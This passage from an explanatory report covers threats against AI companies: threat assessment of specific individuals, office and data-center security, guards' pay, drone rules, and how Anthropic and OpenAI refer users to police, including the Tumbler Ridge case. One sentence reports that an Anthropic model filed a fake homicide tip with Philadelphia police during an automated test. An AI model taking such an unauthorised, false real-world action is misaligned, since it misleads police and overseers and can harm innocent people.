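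Deciding when to close a case matters too. Fein and Vossekuil would let an investigator close a case when she can explain why the person once seemed dangerous, document what has changed, and say why he is unlikely to be a threat in future. They would keep the file for at least several years in case he became a concern again. Anthropic could adopt a similar rule and publish it without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

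A company also has fewer ways to investigate than the police. The Secret Service's method relies on interviewing the person, preferably at home, and on records from courts, employers and sometimes hospitals. A private analyst mostly has the person's messages, footage from the company's own cameras and whatever is public. If the analyst called a critic to ask about his guns, he might reasonably feel the company was trying to intimidate him. Many corporate assessments therefore have to stop before the most informative steps.

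### Three cases at Anthropic

Anthropic tells investors in a filing that it has "experienced threats to employee safety", according to Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*. The filing gives no dates. Police records seen by The Wall Street Journal describe three cases from 2026, and each is worrying for a different reason.

The man who followed an employee into the lobby in April spoke of a killing only as something he had to warn about, but he could still be dangerous. Meloy compared six studies of people who contacted public figures and found that those who later turned up in person were less likely to have sent threats, and more likely to have asked for help or to have a serious mental illness. Fein and Vossekuil describe a similar visitor, who arrives at a mayor's office claiming to have special information that will keep the city safe.

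An analyst should be concerned that he got past a locked door and had a particular executive in mind, five days after the attack on Altman's home. But he also told the guard why he had come, which is a reason for less concern. The important questions are where he got the idea that someone would be killed, and whether he thought he might have to do something about it himself. Anthropic's guards may not have had a chance to ask. According to its spokesman, the company tells its security team to calm people down and not to detain them. This approach sometimes loses the chance to identify a visitor, but it also makes a strange conversation less likely to become a fight.

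The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin the children of its employees. He called this "punishment" for the theft of his work. Police classed the post as a terroristic threat but did not arrest him, and he said he had "no actual desire to physically harm anyone".

His language was the most violent of the three, but gruesome language is poor evidence of a plan. His grievance is more important, because he believed the company had wronged him personally, and revenge for a perceived wrong is one of the eight motives that Fein and Vossekuil found among attackers. His denial doesn't prove he was harmless, since a dangerous man would probably have told the police the same thing. An analyst would want to know whether he had looked for employees' addresses or travelled to San Francisco. He may have used the false name to get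 inside the company, or he may have been an ordinary applicant hiding something in his past. Either way, the false name makes it harder for staff to connect his posts with a later visit.

In June, the Oklahoma man who wanted his money back named both a weapon and a place. His message was also conditional, since he would come with his pistol because, he complained, the company would "refuse to have a real person to contact me". People with this sort of demand are often the easiest to calm. Somebody could phone him about the refund while the police found out whether he had a pistol and was still in Oklahoma, well over a thousand miles from the office. A refund is cheap, and the company would learn much more about his state of mind from the call than from rereading his email, though some managers would object that this rewards a threat.

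Based on the published facts, none of the three had clearly moved from anger to preparation. The man in the lobby, the only one who had not threatened anyone, came closest because he had gone to the office.

### The OpenAI lockdown

A case at OpenAI in November 2025 had more of the warning signs, and most of the information came from protesters. It involved a co-founder of Stop AI, the group whose members had locked the doors of an OpenAI office that February. The account below relies largely on the group's public statement and a report in the technology magazine WIRED.

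Stop AI says that early in the week of November 17, the man assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The victim later said the man told him "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". The group kept the man away from the money, expelled him and told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. He accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. Members stayed in touch with him until Thursday evening, and at that point they did not believe he was armed or an immediate threat.

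On Friday, November 21, he announced online that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He missed a court hearing over the group's blockades, and members found his home in Oakland unlocked and empty. The group then warned the security teams of the major American AI developers. Shortly before 11 a.m., San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told staff there to stay inside and circulated three photographs of him. A senior member of its security team later wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

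A threat assessor would have had many reasons to worry by that Friday. The man had a strong grievance because he believed OpenAI's work would kill the people he loved. He had reportedly given up on nonviolence and had just hit a colleague. TRAP-18 counts such an attack as a warning behaviour if it is the person's first violence. He had lost his place in a group he had helped to found and was facing a criminal case. He knew the offices because he had protested there. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he had also left his laptop and phone behind, so his friends could not reach him.

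The evidence on weapons and on his intentions was much weaker. A police dispatcher said he might have bought weapons, and callers told police he had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices. But Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and that the member he had assaulted feared he might get a weapon. The callers may have known something the group did not, or a fear that he would buy a gun may have become a report that he had bought one as the story was retold. OpenAI could not have found out which was true in a morning, and keeping people indoors for a few hours was a reasonable response to a missing man with his recent history.

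A judge issued a warrant for his arrest because he missed the hearing. Police were still looking for him in early December and warned that he might be armed. He was still missing when Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, wrote about the case for Techdirt that month. No attack followed the lockdown, but that doesn't show whether the alarm was false, the lockdown prevented an attack, or he changed his mind.

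Weiss-Blatt blames the rhetoric around him, arguing that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise vulnerable people. She quotes him as saying that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. Such beliefs probably help explain why he was angry with OpenAI in particular, but looking for them would not have singled him out as dangerous, because the colleagues who reported him believed much the same thing. His conduct set him apart that week, and his fellow campaigners were best placed to see it. If a company treats such groups mainly as suspects, they may be slower to report someone next time.

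### Signs of planned sabotage

Most of this method was developed from attacks on people, and it fits sabotage less well. Someone who is fixated on an executive often reveals it by writing repeatedly, claiming a special relationship or following the person's travels. Data centers attract less of this behaviour. A saboteur may never contact the company, and if he works with a group, no single member has to be fixated on anything. In the Secret Service study, only 16 of the 83 people acted as members of groups.

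The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that studies extremism, recommends in *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action, rather than opposition to AI as such. It points out that many counterterrorism systems look for known organisations, their money or a clear ideology. A resident who is furious about a planning decision, or a worker who blames automation for losing his job, may have no connection with any of these.

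Reconnaissance is difficult to recognise because many people have innocent reasons to study a data center. Residents photograph construction for a planning hearing, journalists ask how much water the cooling uses, and Epoch AI examines satellite pictures of these sites as part of its work. The base-rate problem is therefore at least as bad for people with cameras as for people who send angry emails. A single visit should count for little. It would be more worrying if the same person came back at night, gave the guards a false story and had also talked about destroying the site. In the 2021 plot against an Amazon data center, the plotter's own online posts led to his discovery.

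Employees and contractors are even harder to assess because they can learn about a building without doing anything unusual. An employer would have to notice that a technician was entering rooms or opening plans that his work didn't require, and then find out whether he was planning harm, helping a colleague or just curious.

Analysts also can't assume that someone angry about a building will target only buildings. Many of the people in the Secret Service study considered more than one target. Arthur Bremer, who shot the presidential candidate George Wallace in 1972, had first tried to get close to President Nixon. Meloy and Amman found that in 11% of their cases the attacker hurt someone else instead of the public figure, such as a bodyguard, a relative or an office worker. If a man makes serious threats against a data center, its guards and technicians need to know about him as much as the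 executives do.

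## Protective measures at offices and data centers

An analyst who thinks a man may be dangerous can seldom be sure, so it makes sense to start with measures that do little harm if she is wrong, such as showing his photograph to the guards. Closing a building disrupts hundreds of people's work, and banning him from it may give him a new grievance. Data center operators are less able to respond gradually because they have to build most of the protection before anyone makes a threat.

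### What a company can do at its offices

The mildest measure is a warning to staff. WIRED reported that during the November 2025 lockdown, OpenAI also told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. This makes employees harder for strangers to identify on the street, but it doesn't help at the office, whose address is public. Warnings can also harm the people they describe, since hundreds of employees may remember a man's photograph long after the security team has decided that he is harmless.

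A change of route, like the one that kept an Anthropic executive clear of a protest, protects a few people for a few hours without burdening the protesters. Extra guards and stricter doors protect everyone in the building. According to Lin, the man who reached Anthropic's lobby in April 2026 slipped in behind an employee who had swiped a badge. A door that admits one person at a time would probably have kept him out, but employees would have to queue every morning.

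If the danger is at one place on known days, employees can work from home. Anthropic's San Francisco staff did so for two days in August 2026, when the company feared that its guards would go on strike. The staff have to be in the office only about a quarter of the time, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*, so the disruption was probably small. During its lockdown, OpenAI instead kept people indoors because the man it feared might have been on the street outside. Companies can't send everyone home from a data center, because some technicians and guards have to stay with the machines.

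A company can also ban someone from its premises and call the police if he comes back. In California, an employer can ask a judge for a restraining order against someone who has credibly threatened an employee. That person can dispute the evidence in court, which he can't do when a company only bans him. Both measures work best on people who fear arrest.

AI developers can also close a customer's account. Lin reports that Anthropic did this to the man who told Claude he had an AR-15. Closing an account is unlikely to stop someone who intends to shoot, and it prevents the company from seeing what he would have typed next.

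Closing a building completely means nobody is there for an attacker to hurt. But it also shows that a phone call may be enough to disrupt the company, so closing offices after every threat would probably lead to more threats.

### What executive protection costs

Anthropic spent $2.75 million to protect Dario Amodei in 2025, plus $97,055 on private flights that it said his security program required. It spent another $1.29 million to protect his sister Daniela, the company's president. The board had decided that year to increase protection for both of them and their families, citing security studies, media attention and "heightened security concerns" related to the business. The money paid for bodyguards, home surveillance, and cars with drivers.

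Lin compares this with Meta, which reported about $22.5 million in security costs for Mark Zuckerberg in the same year, more than eight times the figure for Dario Amodei. Of that, $14 million was an allowance for Zuckerberg to protect himself and his family, and about $8.5 million was direct spending by Meta, roughly three times what Anthropic spent on its chief executive. All these figures predate the firebomb at Sam Altman's home, so spending in 2026 may well be higher. Anthropic did not disclose its spending for 2024, so it is impossible to tell how quickly the cost was rising.

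No AI company appears to have published a comparable figure for guarding its offices or data centers. This is probably because publicly traded American companies generally have to report the cost of an executive's personal security as part of the executive's pay, while the cost of guards at a site is reported only as part of general expenses.

At the $22 an hour that the guards' union in San Francisco complains about, staffing one post around the clock costs about $193,000 a year in wages, before the contractor adds its own costs and profit. The $4.04 million that Anthropic spent on the two Amodeis, excluding flights, would pay the wages for about 21 such posts.

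### The guards' pay dispute

The guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices work for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Their union, SEIU-United Service Workers West, represents about 14,000 guards in California and has been negotiating with the contractors since April 2026. The contractors first offered a raise of 25 cents an hour in 2027 and none in the following three years, according to the union's account in Random Lengths News' *A Fight for Dignity* (2026). By mid-September the offer was 65 cents over two years, about 3% for a guard earning $22 an hour. The union wants wages to rise to $30 an hour over time.

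World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商* reports the later offer and also cites a study by the UC Berkeley Labor Center. The median guard in California earns $20.09 an hour, compared with $28.16 for all workers in the state, and only about half of guards have health insurance through their employer. Turnover in the industry was 91.6% in 2024. At that rate, the average guard stays just over a year. These figures cover all kinds of guards, and those at AI companies may stay longer.

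Besides low pay, the guards object to inadequate training and understaffing, according to *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (Jones, 2026). A guard on the union's bargaining committee told World Journal that one or two people sometimes cover 10 to 15 buildings on a night shift at a large technology campus, and that an intruder had once got in and stolen laptops. He has an interest in making the staffing sound bad, but his employer could easily produce the rosters if he were wrong.

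Anthropic's staff worked from home for those two days in August, before anyone had stopped work, because Allied Universal had warned that the guards might strike. *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the union said it knew nothing about a strike, and TechRadar reports that it had not held a vote. The guards did not authorise a strike until September 2. Boguslaw presents the work-from-home email as a response to that vote, but the August reports place the email more than a week earlier.

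KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* reports that thousands of guards across California walked out on September 18. It is unclear how many AI offices were short of guards that day.

Anthropic isn't a party to these negotiations, but a dispute between the two sides can leave its front desk unstaffed. It could help settle a dispute by paying its contractor more. Raising a guard's wage from $22 to $30 an hour would add about $70,000 a year for each post staffed around the clock. A company with a hypothetical 50 such posts would pay $3.5 million more a year, less than Anthropic spent on protecting the Amodeis in 2025. Higher pay should persuade more guards to stay, though it wouldn't guarantee better ones.

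### Fences, power and cooling

Data center operators protect a site in layers, from the outer fence through the gate, building and halls to the racks. Each layer admits fewer people than the one before and gives guards more time to react to an intruder. Bloomberg Government describes biometric checkpoints and robot dogs at some sites.

Contractors complicate security at New Carlisle, which is still expanding, because construction crews will be working for years beside halls full of running chips. An operator can check workers' identities, references and criminal records before letting them in. But a clean record is weak evidence that someone is harmless, so the operator also needs to limit what workers can reach. It can escort them, give them badges that open only the doors they need, and cancel each badge on the day the worker's job ends. Vetting workers won't reveal whether the equipment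 they install was tampered with before it arrived.

Operators usually install more power and cooling units than they need and keep the spares apart, so that one fire or burst pipe doesn't disable them all. Some now build their own substations, which lets them decide who guards the equipment, although the utility still owns the lines that feed it. Anthony Ferrante of the consultancy FTI, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that people overlook the systems that run the cooling, fire suppression and doors. An intruder could use them to shut down the computers without touching a server, possibly from another country, so guards and cybersecurity staff have to protect these systems together.

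If protection fails, the operator has to move work to another site. Companies have rarely practised this, according to Bloomberg Government. Rehearsals cost money and may interrupt the service, so managers have a reason to put them off. An AI developer may also have no idle chips to rehearse with.

### Standards and published advice

In the United States, the companies that own data centers largely decide how well to protect them. As of April 2026, the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new security rules for these sites. IAPS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop a security standard for AI data centers in stages, starting with today's best practice and rising to a level that could resist hostile states. Governments could then require suppliers and buyers of exported chips to meet it, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and customers.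 IAPS also wants governments to fund research into protecting AI hardware, exchange reports of incidents and near misses with companies, and move the supply of important components out of China.

The case for a public standard is that companies suffer only part of the harm from a breach, so they will tend to spend too little on preventing one. This argument is convincing for stolen model weights, which could do harm far beyond the company that lost them, but weaker for a burnt data hall, where the owner pays for most of the damage and already has good reason to prevent it. IAPS still has a strong practical argument for acting soon, because adding protection to a finished building is harder and more expensive than designing it in, and the companies are building very quickly.

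RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A company at the lowest level should be able to stop amateurs, and one at the highest should withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states. Because the scale is about theft, its physical requirements mostly concern who can get near the machines. At higher levels, fewer people have access and the company supervises them more closely. For levels near the top, RAND suggests physically limiting how much data can leave the network that holds the weights. This is feasible because the files are so large (terabytes, according to IAPS).

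RAND thought that companies could not reach the highest security level without help from national security agencies. Google DeepMind has used the scale in its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, to describe how well it should protect its models. The framework states what the company intends to do, and there is little public evidence about which level any particular data center meets. A site that is well protected against theft could still lose power if a power line miles away were damaged.

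Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations addresses a different danger, attack from the air. He argues that data centers are hard to defend because they are large, can't move and depend on several systems working together. Mint's *Decoded*, which draws on his analysis, recommends keeping backups, spreading work over several sites and making sure important information stays available elsewhere. It adds that laws requiring companies to keep data inside a country can block this. The advice suits a bank's records better than an AI training run, which needs thousands of chips close together. Smaller sites nearer to users can take over some tasks but cannot replace the large clusters.

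### Drones and air strikes

Security guards can do very little about a drone flying over a data center. American law treats drones as aircraft, and a company generally may not shoot them down or jam their radio signals without official permission. According to Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence to data center owners, most data centers lack the equipment, training, and legal authority to respond to a drone.

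The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule in May 2026 that would let the owners of important sites apply for restrictions on drone flights. Congress had ordered such a process in 2016 and given the agency 180 days to set it up. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* explains that a standard restriction would usually cover only the owner's property, up to 400 feet above the ground. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule* describes a stricter kind, under which every pilot would need prior approval from the FAA and a sponsoring agency such as the Department of Homeland Security.

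Information technology is one of the 16 sectors eligible to request drone flight restrictions under a proposed FAA rule, but a data center would not qualify automatically. The applicant would have to show that an attack or disruption could have a "debilitating impact" on a region or the whole country, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). That might be easy for a site that runs hospital or banking software but would be harder for one that only trains models, since its loss would mainly delay a company's next product.

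Even a successful applicant would gain no power to interfere with a drone. The applicant could call the police, who could find the pilot using the identification signal that most drones have to broadcast. This should discourage commercial pilots, who could lose their licences, and help the police catch careless hobbyists, but it would not stop someone who has already decided to commit a serious crime. A separate federal rule sets out a framework for stopping unauthorised drones. Law360's *How New Counter-Drone Rule Will Reshape Event Security* predicts that the rule will affect police, event organisers, and airport and stadium operators, so it may do little for data centers.

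Operators can legally add physical defenses to a site. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, suggests screens around exposed equipment and nets that block the view from above. Stokel-Walker, who interviewed him, adds that radar, cameras and radio sensors can give warning of an approaching drone. The warning may leave time to move people to safety, even if nobody on the site is allowed to bring the drone down.

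Russia has gone further since Ukraine struck its data centers. In October 2026 its digital ministry sent companies advice that includes nets, jammers, camouflage and underground construction, according to TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar*. A Russian investor quoted there estimates that protection adds 5 to 10% to the cost of a site, and considers this a bargain compared with losing 87% of the site's value. But he leaves out how likely that loss is. Ignoring the cost of downtime, protection that costs 10% and works perfectly is worth buying only if the site has more than about an 11% chance of such a loss during its lifetime. The chance is easily that high for a large data center near Moscow, but almost certainly not for one in Indiana.

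Nets and screens won't stop a missile or a bomb. Air defence is a job for the state, and it is scarce even for a country at war, so a battery that protects a data center can't protect something else. The Atlantic Council (2026) says that designating cloud computing as critical infrastructure in Ukraine would give it priority for air defence, guaranteed energy and foreign money for rebuilding. President Zelensky said after meeting military leaders on September 25 that the government had decided to strengthen protection of data centers, the Kyiv Independent reports.

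*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that governments should treat data centers as critical infrastructure and spread them over a wider area. Ukraine's experience supports spreading them out. A representative of a Ukrainian internet exchange point told the Kyiv Independent that Russia would have to strike about a hundred sites continuously to be effective. AI developers have instead been moving towards a few enormous campuses, because it is easier to train a model in one place.

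### Whether protection prevents attacks or moves them

It is difficult to show that any of these measures has prevented an attack on an AI company. When no attack occurs, nobody can tell whether security deterred an attacker or there was no attacker to deter. Attacks are also too rare for a useful comparison between well-guarded and poorly guarded companies.

There is better evidence that protection limits harm once an attack has begun. The firebomb at Altman's home burned a gate rather than the house, and the man accused of throwing it did not get past the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. The clearest example comes from outside the industry. In May 2026, attackers killed Amin Abdullah, a security officer at the Islamic Center of San Diego. According to Random Lengths News, police credited him with delaying the attackers, starting the lockdown and helping to protect the children inside. One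 case can't establish how often guards succeed, but it shows that guards, who earn about $42,000 a year, may have to risk their lives.

Protection may also send an attacker elsewhere, as when Arthur Bremer failed to get close to President Nixon and shot George Wallace instead. But research on ordinary crimes such as burglary generally finds that protecting one place moves only some of the crime to other places, and sometimes makes nearby places safer too. Burglars want money and can get it from almost any house, while someone with a grievance against one executive may not care about anybody else. Someone angry about AI in general has many more possible targets, including local officials who have approved a data center.

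A camera at an official's home and police patrols around the date of a vote would cost far less than an executive's bodyguards. If an AI company paid for them, an official who then voted on the company's permit would appear to have taken a bribe, so the county or the state would have to pay.

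## When a company reports a person to the police

Security guards can keep a person out of an office, but only the police can search his home or arrest him. AI companies now report some customers to the police for what they typed to a chatbot, which the customers may have thought nobody would read. Anthropic reported a man who later said he had been joking, while OpenAI decided not to report a user who later killed eight people.

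### From a flagged message to a police report

Anthropic's software first searches conversations for key phrases and other content that might be threatening. The more serious cases go to human reviewers, who can decide to contact the police. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* attributes this account to a Florida arrest report, so it is a police officer's summary and may leave out steps.

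The arrest report concerns a woman in Lee County who allegedly told Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers told the authorities, and court records list a felony charge against her dated September 30. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude as a diary.

OpenAI follows similar steps. In 2025, human moderators reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to intend to hurt someone else, and the company could contact the police if the moderators found an imminent threat, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. To protect their privacy, OpenAI did not automatically refer users who talked about suicide to the police. It now also investigates a small number of serious cases more closely.

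Human reviewers slow this process, but they can read the rest of a conversation and notice that a "threat" is part of a novel. They also check what the software flags before anything goes to the police. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models filed a fake homicide tip with the Philadelphia police during an automated test in July 2026, and that the company told the police about it 81 days later.

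Once reviewers decide that a threat is serious, the company can close the account, refer the case to the police, or do both. It has a lot of information it could share. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, conversations, and IP addresses, which identify an internet connection and give a rough location. The police have received much more of this information in some cases than in others.

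### The AR-15 case

On August 14, 2026, a San Francisco man wrote to Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The San Francisco Standard obtained the police report and published the story on September 4. Anthropic reported the chat to the city's police four days after it took place, according to Freedom Bunker, which relays the Standard's timeline. Common Dreams says Anthropic contacted police in 2025, which conflicts with the other accounts.

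Anthropic told the police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" and banned his account, which a spokesperson called its standard practice. But the company refused to show officers the messages, citing its own policy. The man, who said he had been joking, told the Standard that he was embarrassed.

Anthropic's description of the man is hard to reconcile with its refusal. Its policy on government requests requires a subpoena, a warrant or other valid legal process before it hands over user data. The policy makes an exception if Anthropic believes that an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death and that the information may prevent it. Either its staff thought the man was about to kill everyone at the company, in which case the exception applied, or they gave the police too strong a description.

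The explanation may be innocent. After four quiet days, staff may have thought the man dangerous but not about to act. Or a separate legal team may have treated the officers' request for the messages as an ordinary government request. Either way, the police couldn't check the summary they had against the messages. They couldn't see whether the man had named a place or a date, or what he had discussed with Claude before. They may have been able to check the rifle, because California keeps records of legal gun sales.

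Anthropic gave the police much more information in a later case. On November 24, 2026, a South Korean man in his 40s, angry at Claude's answers, wrote that he would go to the company's headquarters and blow it up. Anthropic sent his messages and personal information to the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). Investigators traced his IP address to an apartment in Namyangju, near Seoul.

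Officers searched the apartment on December 2, with a police special forces unit standing by, and found no explosives. The man said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. The police decided he was not dangerous and ended the search, though they were still considering whether they could charge him. It is unclear whether the FBI also received Claude's side of the conversation, which could have shown how the quarrel developed.

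### What American law allows

The main federal law on handing over messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing their contents. One exception lets a company give messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires it to do so without delay.

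The company decides for itself whether there is an emergency, and it may still say nothing. The exception permits a report without requiring one.

Except in an emergency, the police normally need a search warrant to read a user's messages. To get one, they must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. A subpoena, which is much easier to obtain, is enough for basic account details such as a name and email address. Anthropic's report on government requests makes the same distinction between content and account details. The police can also ask a company to preserve an account's data while they apply for a warrant, so Anthropic's refusal in San Francisco did not have to be final.

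The act defines the "contents" of a message to include information about its substance or meaning. If the act applied, Anthropic needed an exception to tell the police what the man had said, just as it would have needed one to send them his exact words. Anthropic therefore had little legal reason to provide a summary and withhold the text.

The act may not cover chatbots, because Congress wrote it for services such as email and a conversation with Claude involves only one person. Even if the same legal exception applies, conversations with Claude may be more private than most email. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that people use Claude for legal research and therapy-like conversations.

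A separate body of law determines whether the state can punish someone for his words. The First Amendment does not protect true threats, but the Supreme Court made them harder to prove in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer, some telling her to die. The Court ruled that prosecutors must show the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his words as threatening violence. It isn't enough that a reasonable person would have found them frightening.

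That test could help someone who typed a threat to a chatbot, because he might honestly have believed that no human would see it. The defence will become less convincing as more people learn that companies review conversations. The Florida law in the Lee County case covers a written threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", which might include a chat that Anthropic's staff can read.

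Jokes and exaggeration also have some legal protection. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man had said at an anti-war rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. The Supreme Court called this political hyperbole and overturned his conviction. The man in San Francisco used a similar phrase, but he claimed to have a rifle already, and he wasn't speaking to a crowd that laughed at the remark, as Watts was.

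The test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. The state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if he means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. An essay arguing that people should someday burn down data centers would usually be protected speech, but urging an angry crowd at the gate to set fire to the building now would not. The test has little bearing on private chats, since a person who writes only to a chatbot isn't urging anyone else to act.

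These tests limit only what the government can punish, so Anthropic or OpenAI can lawfully report a statement to the police even if prosecutors could not bring a case over it.

### The companies' own rules

Anthropic has given itself more freedom to report a user on its own initiative than to answer a police request. Its privacy policy, in effect since September 10, 2026, lets it disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", as Tom's Hardware quotes it. The harm doesn't have to be imminent or involve physical injury, so a threat to burn down an empty, half-built data center would probably qualify.

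*Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to similar wording in the version of the policy that took effect in July. It argues that "good faith" and "reasonably necessary" are standards the company applies to itself, and that a future government could exploit them to get information about activists or journalists' sources. The forum rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text, but the concern about self-applied standards is reasonable. The change was smaller than the post suggests, because Anthropic's older policy already allowed the company to disclose data when it judged this necessary to protect anyone's health and safety.

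OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes the company's rule in more detail. When a conversation suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates and assesses the risk using structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also takes into account that a user may be about to hurt someone even if they don't mention a target, a weapon or a date.

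That flexibility makes sense, because a person planning an attack has no particular reason to explain the whole plan to ChatGPT. It also gives reviewers more discretion. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence it now requires.

There is also little public information about how often companies use these powers. Anthropic reported no emergency requests from law enforcement for the second half of 2025, but that figure leaves out the cases that Anthropic itself referred to the police.

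### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI rewrote its criteria partly because of a decision it made in June 2025. After an automated review flagged a ChatGPT account for messages about gun violence, OpenAI debated internally whether to call the police but only banned the account. It confirmed to BetaKit (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*) that the ban was for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities". On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed two relatives at home and then five children and an educator at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

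British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* describes the complaint, which alleges that the reviewers considered the user a credible risk and recommended going to the authorities. It also alleges that the company's leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for a threat that was both credible and imminent. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the user and did not tell the police, but no court has tested the allegation that the reviewers recommended doing so.

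If the complaint is accurate, the word "imminent" is probably why the company did not report her to the police. The shooting was eight months away, so even reviewers who had correctly identified her as dangerous would have struggled to show that she was about to attack. The requirement suits a case like a man saying he is on his way to an office with a gun, but it works badly when someone moves towards violence slowly, as happens in many attacks.

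OpenAI defended its decision not to call the police partly on grounds of privacy. British Columbia replies that the company's policy for users outside the United States and Europe allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. This seems to be a good answer, because it means OpenAI could have called the police. The dispute is therefore over OpenAI's judgement of the risk.

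The user opened a second ChatGPT account after her ban, OpenAI disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that OpenAI also said it would have referred the original account to the police under its new criteria. In the letter, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban and to pass information to the Canadian authorities more quickly. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

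A report might not have prevented the shooting. Mother Jones notes that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the user. Evidence of an interest in gun violence might have persuaded them to act, or they might have filed it without acting.

Outsiders can't judge this well without the conversations. OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, including details of the shooter's interactions with its products, and OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

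### Reporting a joke and missing an attack

If the man in San Francisco was joking, Anthropic reported a harmless customer to the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI did not report a user who went on to kill. A company that changes its threshold for reporting will make one of these mistakes less often and the other more often. Because attackers are so rare, even a careful rule will lead companies to report many harmless people.

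The best threshold for reporting someone depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a needless report, and on how often the police can stop an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a police visit to a harmless person. If a report always prevented the attack, a company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking. If the police could prevent only one attack in five, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 200, and 199 of every 200 people at that threshold would be harmless.

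Someone who thinks police visits are more harmful would set a higher threshold for reporting. A visit can be frightening, and armed officers who expect a bomb or a rifle may hurt someone by mistake. Fear of being reported may also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they would never act on. A user who does intend violence can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company will see the conversation.

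Companies have a financial reason to report too much. Besides British Columbia's case, OpenAI faces 37 other American lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge. A customer who gets an unnecessary visit from the police will usually have suffered less harm than those plaintiffs and have a weaker claim. According to Common Dreams, Eric Goldman, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, sympathised somewhat with Anthropic because it could be liable if it kept quiet and a crime followed. But he warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will face more pressure to report people they know shouldn't be targets.

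Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation after the shooting. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a lower, mandatory standard for reporting could harm privacy, and compared it to asking Google to monitor and report on everyone's email. AI companies already scan chats for threats, so the comparison is a little unfair, but a legal duty would give them a strong reason to scan more and to report anything doubtful. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, adds that these companies already hold huge amounts of sensitive information and can largely decide how to use it.

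Some reports have led to convictions. In March 2026 a Florida man talked to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. The conviction doesn't prove he would have attacked her, but it is a reason not to judge referrals only by the cases where the customer turned out to be joking.

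### When the company is the target

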